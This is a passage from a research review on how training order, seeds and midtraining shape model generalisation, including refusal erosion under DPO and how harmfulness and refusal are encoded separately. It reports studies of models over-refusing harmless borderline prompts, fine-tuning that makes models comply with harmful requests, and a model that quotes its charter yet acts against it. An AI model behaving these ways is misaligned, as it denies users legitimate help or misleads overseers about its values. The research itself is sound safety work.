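| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 | 50.7 | 15.9 |
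| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 | 15.0 |

The branch that saw the safety text first lost a larger share of its refusals than the other branch, by 15 points. If only exposure to safety text mattered, the two losses would have been about equal. Both branches trained on the same data, from the first token of pretraining to the last preference pair, and had the same starting weights, number of training tokens and later stages. The difference must therefore come from the position of the safety text or from chance.

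The branch trained on safety text before web text lost about as many refusals as the original web branch on AdvBench and XSTest, and more on BeaverTails. So 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to remove the protection. This looks like forgetting, in which new training overwrites the effects of old training. The protection did survive the fine-tuning between the safety text and DPO, so the safety text doesn't have to come immediately before DPO, but too much other pretraining in between removes its effect. Lu and colleagues tried only one length of intervening web text, so the experiment does not show whether the protection fades gradually or disappears early. The result also doesn't mean that the latest stage always matters most, since the forum posts had a larger effect on the two-feature model when they came earlier.

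Chance is the main remaining alternative explanation. The three seeds varied fine-tuning and the stages after it, and each branch seems to have gone through its final window only once. If so, the reported margins of error leave out random differences between windows. Lu and colleagues also trained a branch on the safety text in a single pass of 219 million tokens, instead of repeating it to fill 500 million. This branch kept most of the protection, so chance differences between windows probably don't explain the effect of safety text. The order result was not checked with a second pair of windows, though a gap of 10 to 19 points on all three test sets would be large to arise by chance.

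The test prompts were new to the models but asked for familiar kinds of harm. The order control therefore shows that the path affects how a model sorts harmful requests, but it doesn't show how large the effect is on entirely new kinds of requests.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing on a larger scale and found that it was often best to start partway through. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, at first using only web text judged safe. From a chosen point onward, they added harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals. With ordinary text generation, models given this material from 20 or 60 per cent of the way through often complied with the fewest harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the 20 per cent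 start did best.

This is compatible with the order control, because all the models that received safety material were still receiving it at the end of pretraining. But models that started later also received less of it in total. Sam and colleagues note that more material did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. The OLMo experiment is smaller but is stronger evidence about order, because it holds the amount constant.

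### Other methods, models and window sizes

The protection also appeared when the later training used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Lu and colleagues trained the fine-tuned web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding each correct answer. Both improved from almost no correct answers to about 59 per cent. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. With a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. The branches learned both tasks equally well, so learning less does not explain the safety branch's smaller losses.

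The effect also appeared in Pythia-1B, a language model from a different family. After about 50 billion tokens of pretraining and a final window, DPO lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 25.3 points, from 84.3 to 59.0 per cent, and the safety branch's by 10.5 points, from 79.6 to 69.1 per cent. The safety branch refused more often than the web branch after DPO, although it had refused less often before.

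The protection shrank when the final window was small compared with the training before it. On OLMo, with overlapping test prompts included, a 500-million-token window gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds), and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The later checkpoints were also more mature, and the most mature one still refused nearly all AdvBench prompts after DPO, so there was little erosion to prevent on that set.

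Lu and colleagues therefore also shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. With 50 million tokens the protection was still clear, but with 5 million it was close to zero. This rules out maturity as an explanation, though the shorter windows also contained less safety text in absolute terms. If the effect depends on relative size, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the original 1 per cent. The experiment did not test a window that large, so the size of the effect in a fully trained model remains unknown.

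### The category of harm or the readiness to refuse

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. Lu and colleagues tested this with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline prompts that models often refuse by mistake. In a separate set of generated replies, the safety branch's protection was 13.5 points on these prompts, compared with a range of 3.1 points (AdvBench) to 13.2 points (the unsafe XSTest prompts) on the harmful sets. If the safety text had made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it should have preserved refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones.

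A moving threshold explains the figures better. Suppose the model computes something like a harm score for each request and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold, and that DPO raises this threshold less in the safety branch. The two branches then treat a request differently only if its score lies between their thresholds. Few AdvBench requests would lie there, since both branches still refused most of them after DPO, but borderline requests often would, whether or not they were harmful. This explanation fits the Pythia results less well, because the safety branch still refused many more harmful requests than the other branch, yet both refused about 38 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

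WildGuard also classifies whether a reply is harmful, and on this measure the OLMo branches differed weakly at most. The extra refusals therefore prevented little measurable harm, possibly because a model this small often answers a dangerous request without giving any useful information.

A chat model sorts requests by refusing some of them, so the training path did move its decision boundary. But a boundary can move because the model represents harm differently, or because the level of harm at which it refuses has changed. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct inside a model.

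Such a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position in the text. Zhao and colleagues compared two positions: the end of the user's request, and the end of the fixed marker that follows it and tells the model to reply. At each position they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by

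s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average),

where h is the hidden state and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful group.

At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model went on to mistakenly refuse mostly resembled the harmless group, and harmful requests that it wrongly answered mostly resembled the harmful group. At the end of the marker, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them. Therefore, when the model refused a harmless request, it often had not misclassified the request as harmful.

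To test for cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions from averages of a model's hidden states. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for answered ones, measured at the end of the marker. Adding either direction to the hidden states could make a model refuse harmless requests, so this result alone could not show that the two directions did different things.

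They therefore changed the task. After a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Without intervention the model should say "No", which is also a typical start to a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made a refusal more likely. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the two directions differ in certain layers, across five model families.

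Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal for those requests barely changed. DPO on OLMo may also have changed refusals while leaving the harmfulness signal almost intact, although its data did not target refusals.

However, the harmfulness signal is not always right. Among harmful requests that the models answered, it identified 94 per cent as harmful in Llama 2 but only 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have answered many of these requests because they failed to classify them as harmful.

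Measuring the harmfulness signal in the OLMo branches before and after DPO would help show whether that signal or the readiness to refuse had changed. If the signals matched but the refusals differed, the final window would have affected only the readiness to refuse. Lu and colleagues instead measured activity along a refusal direction, which did not clearly separate the branches. In a single-seed comparison, DPO also moved the weights of both branches by almost the same amount. The pattern of refusals on OLMo favours a change in readiness, but the internal cause is unknown.

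Sam and colleagues' results also suggest that the timing of safety material in training can affect recognition and refusal differently. They trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal activity to tell safe text from harmful text. The classifier worked best when safety material had been present from the start of pretraining, especially if the harmful text carried a warning tag. But with ordinary text generation, these models were often not the best at resisting harmful requests.

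Earlier training can also affect whether refusals spread to requests that a model should answer. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two-layer transformers that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring which one from worked examples. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others began with one task 90 per cent of the time and moved gradually to an equal mixture.

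Bruijns and colleagues then trained the networks to refuse one task and continue with the other. Networks given the uneven start rarely refused the wrong task, while those trained equally on both often did so early in the refusal training. The equally trained networks used the same attention block for both tasks, and disabling it damaged performance on both. In the other networks, disabling that block cut accuracy on one task to 2 per cent but left the other at 99 per cent. Refusal can apparently spread more easily between tasks that use the same parts of the network.

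The uneven schedule differs in overall task mix as well as order, with one task making up about 70 per cent of it instead of 50. The comparison also leaves out the 78 of 100 equally trained networks that never learned to handle new strings well. It is useful evidence about how refusals might spread to harmless requests, but it isolates the effect of the training path less well than the order control does.

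### Fine-tuning seeds and measured harmfulness

A new fine-tuning seed can change how many harmful requests a chat model answers, even when the earlier training and the data stay the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets with the safety-related questions removed, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

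Fine-tuning substantially raised the score in every combination, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes through the same data, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Both models generated their replies partly at random, so the difference combines that randomness with the effect of the training seed.

The second source can be large. *The Instability of Safety* reports that the same model decided differently on 18 to 28 per cent of harmful prompts across 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Fraser and colleagues therefore also tested their models with random word choice turned off. The scores still varied between runs, and this remaining variation came from the training seed.

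Lu and colleagues also turned off random word choice, and the average erosion they measured varied by less than a point between seeds, which is small compared with the 8.2 points of protection. If it had varied as much as in Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, comparing one run per branch could have shown no protection or the opposite effect.

The seeds in these experiments affect only the training that follows pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that which requests a model declines depends more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

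## Pretraining runs that differ only in their seed

The pretraining seed can affect how well a model generalises from its fine-tuning examples. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on the same data, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned every model on the same new task and tested it on a kind of question absent from the fine-tuning examples. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the models had finished pretraining with almost the same loss.

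### A map the models have to work out

The pretraining data consist of seven kinds of geometric statement about 5,175 cities on a flat map. The statements identify each city only by an arbitrary code. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The data never include the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer their positions from these statements, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances.

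In the fine-tuning task, the model receives four cities and must give the angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth, with a sign for the direction of the turn. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities are either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The novel questions mix cities from the two groups.

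A model can answer the fine-tuning questions correctly with two maps that are misaligned. Suppose its internal map of the Americas is rotated by 30 degrees relative to its map of everywhere else. Questions within the Americas still get the right answer, because rotating both lines of a question by the same amount doesn't change the angle between them. But if a question compares a line in the Americas with a line in Europe, the answer is 30 degrees off. The fine-tuning examples don't constrain this rotation, but the answers on novel inputs depend on it, as with the difference w1 − w2 in the two-feature model. Pretraining does constrain it, because many of the pretraining statements relate cities in different groups.

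Because Yang and Park know the true map, they can measure how well a model's representation matches it. They give the model each city's code, record its hidden states after the fifth of six layers, and fit a linear formula that predicts the city's coordinates from them. To check whether the two groups share one map, they fit the formula on one group and apply it to the other. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average position).

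The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and strongly negative when the two maps don't match. For a category like harmfulness, nobody has a true map to compare a model's representation with.

### Similar loss, different generalisation

All 278 final pretraining losses lay within a 5 per cent band. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on new questions within a group was 89 per cent. On mixed questions, the runs fell into these ranges:

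| Accuracy on mixed questions | Runs |
|---|---|
| 40% or more | 3 |
| 30% to 40% | 12 |
| 20.5% to 30% | 47 |
| 20.5% or less | 216 |

Random guessing would score 6 per cent, and always giving the most common angle would score 10 per cent. Yang and Park set the threshold at 20.5 per cent, just above the best score among models whose pretraining contained no statements linking the two groups. By this standard, more than three quarters of the runs did not generalise across groups at all.

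These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point during fine-tuning. A developer without mixed questions could not identify that point. Two of the better runs were examined more closely, and their accuracy had fallen to between 25 and 27 per cent by the end.

Pretraining loss predicted generalisation poorly. The correlation was −0.41, but only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the best 15, about as many as random selection would give. To remove the remaining differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 runs from the point where each had first reached a loss of 0.96. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent.

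Fine-tuning seeds mattered much less than pretraining seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each and attributed 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy to the pretraining seed. In a separate set of seven models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each, the two best models never fell below 31 per cent accuracy and the two worst never exceeded 10 per cent. Models near the threshold were less predictable, and one scored anywhere from 9 to 31 per cent.

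This is consistent with the large effect of fine-tuning seeds on BERT. Those 100 classifiers shared one pretrained model, so the experiment could not compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Each classifier also had a new layer with random starting weights, whereas here the fine-tuning seed changed only the order of the examples.

### Starting weights combined with data orders

A run might do well because of its starting weights or because of its data order. Yang and Park took ten seeds from across the range and pretrained a model for each of the 90 pairings of one seed's starting weights with another's data order. If some starting weights were good in themselves, they should have done well with most data orders.

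A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). The best of the ten seeds had scored 41 per cent, but its starting weights averaged 15 per cent with the other orders, and its order averaged 18 per cent with the other starting weights. The best new combination scored 36 per cent and came from two seeds that had originally scored 30 and 25 per cent.

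The result suggests that the starting weights alone do not decide the outcome, and that no data order helps regardless of the starting weights. A developer therefore could not reuse the starting weights from a successful run with reshuffled data and expect the new run to succeed. Dodge and colleagues' results for fine-tuning BERT also suggested that particular combinations of starting weights and data order matter more than either factor alone.

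Good combinations of starting weights and data order may have nothing special in common. Each combination had only one pretraining run, and in Jordan's image networks a tiny change to one starting weight had about as much effect as a new seed. If pretraining on the cities is equally sensitive, any change to the starting weights or the order gives a new random result. Repeating a successful combination with one starting weight slightly changed would test this.

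### Supplying the true coordinates

To test whether a better representation would improve generalisation, Yang and Park gave some models the cities' true coordinates. A linear formula, learned during training, turned each city's two coordinates into a list of 128 numbers. They added this list to the model's hidden state at the last character of the city's code, before every layer except the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. In a control condition, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so each city had a consistent but wrong position.

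| Coordinates supplied | Questions within a group | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 87% | 17% |
| True | 97% | 90% |

The shuffled coordinates also gave the model an extra label for each city but didn't help with mixed questions, so the improvement must have come from the correct geometry. When Yang and Park removed the true coordinates at test time, accuracy fell to chance or below, which confirms that the model was using them.

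This experiment used a separate program with somewhat different tasks and settings, so its scores can only be compared with each other. It shows that a correct map is enough for good generalisation, but not that differences between maps explain the differences among the 278 runs, none of which received coordinates from outside.

### Copying a representation or copying behaviour

Yang and Park therefore also copied representations from one ordinary run to another. They gave a poor run (the recipient) some extra pretraining on ordinary text, with an additional loss of

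‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the recipient's hidden state after layer 5 for a text x, and h_teacher(x) is the hidden state of one of the three best runs (the teacher) at the same place. Reducing this loss makes the recipient's internal activity more like the teacher's. The additional loss stayed on during fine-tuning.

For comparison, they copied the teacher's behaviour by training the recipient to give each possible next token the same probability as the teacher did. Accuracy on mixed questions was as follows:

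| Method | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% |
| Copying behaviour | 7% | 7% |
| Copying the representation | 28% | 27% |

Copying behaviour made the recipients' predictions more like the teacher's, reducing a standard measure of the difference between their probabilities by 57 per cent for one recipient and 78 per cent for the other. Generalisation did not improve, and giving the behaviour loss five times the weight raised accuracy only to between 10 and 11 per cent. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text but differ internally in a way that affects later fine-tuning, which would explain why pretraining loss is so uninformative.

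Extra pretraining without a teacher didn't help, and neither did training the recipient to stay close to its own earlier hidden states. The copied representation also had to be maintained during fine-tuning. When ordinary fine-tuning followed the copying, one recipient reached 20 per cent and then fell to 13 per cent.

This suggests that fine-tuning can damage a useful representation. In the original runs, models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better (correlation −0.40). Yang and Park then fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty on changes to their representations. Models with poor representations could no longer fit even the questions within a group, where accuracy now ranged from 10 to 86 per cent. Without the penalty, they had apparently fitted these questions by changing their representations in ways that did not carry over to mixed questions.

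The copying results do not fully explain the original ranking of the runs. When Yang and Park copied 274 different teachers into the same recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated with the teacher's accuracy under the penalty (correlation 0.70). But in a smaller test with 29 teachers and three recipients, the gains did not rise with the teacher's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21). Copying seems to transfer how well a representation supports the task when fine-tuning can change it only slowly. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how much of that representation survives.

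### Two groups kept apart in pretraining

Yang and Park also pretrained models on data in which no statement linked the Americas to the rest of the world. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models passed the threshold on mixed questions. They then trained such models further on all seven kinds of statement with cities from both groups, which supplied the missing relations only after pretraining. The two maps became less sharply separated but did not merge, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold.

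One of the separated models rose to 32 per cent after copying the representation of a teacher that was trained on mixed statements from the start. A small transformer can therefore hold a joint map, but late training on the missing relations did not produce one. This comparison isolates the effect of order less well than the one on refusal, because the amounts of each kind of data also differed.

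### Replication in Pythia

The Pythia family includes models with 160 million and 410 million weights, each size with ten public pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about 400 invented people, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city is in. For 240 of the people, the training examples also included questions about which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on this question for the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts that they had learned separately. Random guessing would score 5 per cent.

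Accuracy varied less across seeds than in the city experiment, ranging from 21 to 32 per cent for the smaller models and from 30 to 54 per cent for the larger ones. Each model had only one fine-tuning run in this comparison, so some of the spread may come from fine-tuning.

Copying a representation helped here too. The table compares copying with ordinary fine-tuning and with a control that kept the recipient close to its own pretrained representation. The ranges for the larger models cover different layers and strengths of the added loss.

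| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held to its own representation | Copied representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 22% | 26% | 40% |
| 410 million, first recipient | 28% | 34–42% | 47–56% |
| 410 million, second recipient | 37% | 31–37% | 48–55% |

Training the recipient to copy the teacher's behaviour again gave accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the recipient's next-token predictions came to match the teacher's 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

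The benefit appeared only in layers near the output. An earlier trial on the larger models used shallower layers and a stronger loss and found no advantage, so Yang and Park changed both settings. These results support the claim that representations affect fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence that pretraining seeds matter as much in language models as in the city experiment.

None of this measures how far two harmfulness classifiers would differ. The city world is artificial, and the largest model has 410 million weights. The output in the city task is also a number rather than a category. A 30-degree shift makes an angle wrong, but a similar shift in a harm score changes a classifier's label only if the text was near the decision boundary.

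### Why early training can persist

The models' internal maps differed between runs early in pretraining, and these differences lasted to the end. This is evidence against the convergence hypothesis for models of this size and fits older evidence that early training can have lasting effects.

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) compares neural networks with animals whose vision is permanently impaired if they cannot see properly early in life. Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained an image network on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs and then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. When they limited the blur to 40 passes and varied its starting point, it did most harm around pass 30 and little or none late in training. Turning the images upside down or shuffling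 the labels early on had no lasting effect.

To explain this, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. This dependence rose quickly early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. Blurred images contain little fine detail, so the network came to rely mostly on its top layer. It reorganised, with its middle layers taking on a larger role, only if the images became sharp soon enough.

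Later work has weakened the claim that such damage is permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a different network, but greatly reduced it by resetting the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) to its initial value when the blur ended. Part of the damage had apparently persisted because the later steps were too small to undo it. The damage was harder to repair when only some classes had been blurred. The network then often confused those classes with others, although its overall accuracy could remain high.

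Early training can also reduce accuracy on new inputs when nothing is wrong with the data. A company that updates a content filter every day might continue from yesterday's weights, which is called a warm start, instead of training a new network on all the data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training a network on half of their CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. With the Adam optimiser, it reached 74.4 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 78.0 per cent for a network trained on all the images from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well. A warm start lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss has no separate minima where training could get stuck, by less than one percentage point.

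Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap, but the resulting weights barely resembled those from the first round, and training took as long as starting from scratch. Their own remedy shrinks all the weights toward zero and adds a little random noise before each new round. This mostly preserves the network's answers while making the network easier to change. Pawlak later removed the gap by resetting the learning rate. In terms of the two-feature model, these remedies reduce path dependence by weakening the old weights' influence.

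Over many tasks, a network can also lose some of its general ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell apart two classes of photograph, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not become harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. In an earlier account, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Penalising large weights prevented most of the loss, as did repeatedly resetting a few little-used units to random values.

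The effect looks milder in language models so far. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in repeated cycles and measured how efficiently each could then learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it less efficiently, though the decline was relatively small. The number of training blocks before the decline began grew with model size to the power 0.83, so doubling the size multiplied that number by about 1.8. By extrapolation, a model with a billion weights would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt changes of data are not the only cause. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports the related problem that longer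 pretraining sometimes produces a worse model after fine-tuning.

The order of data can have lasting effects on larger models as well. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with up to a billion weights ended with a higher loss on English if they had trained on other data first. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models keep traces of a first language after an abrupt switch to another, even though nothing in the training procedure makes them less able to change as training goes on.

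*Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu and Gurevych, 2024) tested novel kinds of input, whereas most of the experiments above tested familiar ones. Liu and Gurevych first trained only the top layers of a network, then unfroze the lower layers one block at a time, without changing the data. On handwritten digits, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 33.4 to 54.1 per cent, while accuracy on clean images stayed near 99 per cent. The 33.4 per cent figure is an average of runs that varied widely. Even with the best timing for unfreezing, the gains elsewhere were smaller, at 2.7 and 4.3 points on two collections of pictures in unfamiliar styles and about 2.3 points on language inference in languages other than English.

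### Predicting generalisation before the novel inputs arrive

Before any novel inputs are available, a developer with several pretrained models would like to know which one will generalise. In the city experiment, neither pretraining loss nor the shape of the internal map predicted this well. Summary measures of the map, including how well the two groups fitted together, had correlations with accuracy on mixed questions of at most 0.16 in absolute value. Yang and Park can change generalisation by replacing a representation, but they cannot say which of its properties matters.

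Yang and Park ran a more useful test, which checked whether the pretrained model already contained the answer to a fine-tuning question. They gave the model questions up to the equals sign and fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicted the correct angle from the model's hidden state. They fitted the probe only on questions within a group and did not train the model itself. The top-scoring tenth of runs on this probe contained 7 of the 15 best runs, where random selection would find one or two. The probe still missed more than half of them, and the numbers are too small to show that it is better than selecting by loss.

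After the first 4 per cent of fine-tuning, ranking the runs by their accuracy on questions within a group also gave roughly the right order for generalisation. By the end, most runs had learned these questions whether or not they generalised. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the representation, a run that generalised had higher accuracy within a group than one that did not about 95 per cent of the time. A developer can make both checks without novel inputs, but only after choosing the task and collecting examples of it.

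Hebbar and Hubinger argued in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that high path dependence should make checks during training more reliable, because properties that a model acquires early tend to persist. The 266 runs that Yang and Park fine-tuned from an earlier point in pretraining provide a test of this. Accuracy on mixed questions from the earlier point correlated at 0.84 with accuracy from the final model, so a trial fine-tuning partway through pretraining would have identified many of the better runs. The earlier point was when each run reached the required loss, which took anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent of its pretraining. For the slowest runs, the earlier model was nearly or exactly the final one, so the correlation somewhat overstates how early the better runs could be identified.

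Persistence helps only if the check measures a property that predicts generalisation. Yang and Park also tested every run on the pretraining tasks at 42 points, but the results never distinguished the runs that would generalise from those that would not. Liu and Gurevych likewise found that two common measures of how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights did not reliably predict accuracy on novel inputs. The measures still helped in choosing when to unfreeze the lower layers, because unfreezing them once the measures had stabilised usually worked better than unfreezing them at a random time.

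The 2022 argument also depends on later training preserving the property. In the city experiment, the data mixture stayed the same throughout pretraining, which probably helped the property persist. But in the order control on refusal, later web text removed the protection, so a check made before training on that text would have been misleading.

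## The same fine-tuning examples after different preparation

Developers can also use earlier training to try to get the behaviour they want in novel cases that the fine-tuning examples leave open. One method, called midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents about the desired behaviour, such as articles and reports, instead of example answers. In 2026, Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues proposed a version called model spec midtraining and reported that it could make later fine-tuning generalise as intended. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) then tested how robust such effects are in models with up to 110 billion weights.

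### Two rules that fit the same decisions

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher could follow a profit rule and choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run needs. The run then goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules settle ties.

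Suppose two qualified crews bid for a run. Crew A has had two runs this year and crew B has had nine. If A asks for 800 coins and B for 1,200, A gets the run under both the charter and the profit rule, so a training example with this answer fits either rule. If A asks for 1,200 and B for 800, A still gets the run under the charter, but B gets it under the profit rule.

The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model, on 190 million tokens. The text for one copy described dispatchers who follow the charter, and the text for another described dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then received the same general instruction training and were fine-tuned on the same 8,192 dispatch decisions, for which the two rules always gave the same answer. The researchers tested them on decisions for which the rules gave different answers.

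| Midtraining documents | Choices that follow the documents, after ambiguous examples only | The same, after 2% of examples favoured the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The middle column shows that two copies trained on different documents behaved in nearly opposite ways after fine-tuning on the same examples. When fine-tuning began, the copies differed only in their weights, like the two-feature model after different first stages. But their training data as a whole also differed, so this comparison, unlike the order control on refusal, does not isolate the effect of the training path.

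### A few contradicting examples

The right-hand column shows that the effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with decisions that favoured the other rule reversed the charter model's preference and eliminated the profit model's majority.

This is probably because both rules fit the ambiguous examples equally well, so only the 164 contradicting examples distinguish them. The charter model also changed more than the profit model, perhaps because pretraining had already given both some tendency to choose the cheaper option.

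More midtraining did not solve the problem. Across three models, changing the mixture of fine-tuning examples altered behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining. In the smallest model tried, with 4 billion weights, no amount of midtraining affected behaviour.

The reversal appeared in the model's decisions but not in what it said about its values. In conversation, the charter model that had seen contradicting examples discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that had seen only ambiguous examples. But as the charter's crew became more expensive, the model that had seen only ambiguous examples kept choosing it, while the one that had seen contradicting examples chose it much less often.

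Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. Results can vary a lot with the random seed, so small differences between conditions are unreliable. A fall from 90 to 13 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, however, especially as models of other sizes showed the same sensitivity.

### Rules that the examples never demonstrate

Developers also hope that midtraining will teach rules they have no examples for. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that openly favoured the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The other two clauses appeared only in the midtraining documents. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully whether or not they had been midtrained on the charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised correct behaviour from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a model with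 27 billion weights.

Even this gain came partly from examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced stories of dispatchers applying the two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses, the gain shrank in both models. This matters for a harmfulness classifier because no one can write examples of a kind of request they haven't anticipated.

In a second setting, the documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a truth value can be "Perhaps". The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the language's unusual rules and left out four others. Further fine-tuning made models follow the demonstrated rules more often, but it made them follow the other four, which they had already learned from the documents, less often.

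The method of fine-tuning also changed the result. Baines and colleagues midtrained another model, Gemma-4-26B, and then fine-tuned it on ambiguous decisions in two ways. When it learned by imitating correct answers, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34 per cent over a control model. When it learned by reinforcement, without writing out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 per cent, and both models preferred the cheaper crew. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

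Other evidence is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding favourable text about AI systems to pretraining improved later behaviour, and that the improvement persisted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. According to Baines and colleagues, a team at Anthropic found benefits that lasted through reinforcement learning, while a team at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear during training in reasoning. Baines and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction stage short and used public methods, so AI companies may get better results with their own methods. The researchers' experiments show that midtraining can fail, though not that it must, under conditions that ordinary training might well include.

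### Changing the instruction and keeping the answers

Inoculation prompting changes the instruction that precedes each training example but not the answer. Two teams introduced it in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish, in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and removed it for testing, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction to capitalise instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

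Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising. If the instruction already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, the model makes little error on the language of the answer. Training then does little to change the weights in a way that would produce Spanish everywhere.

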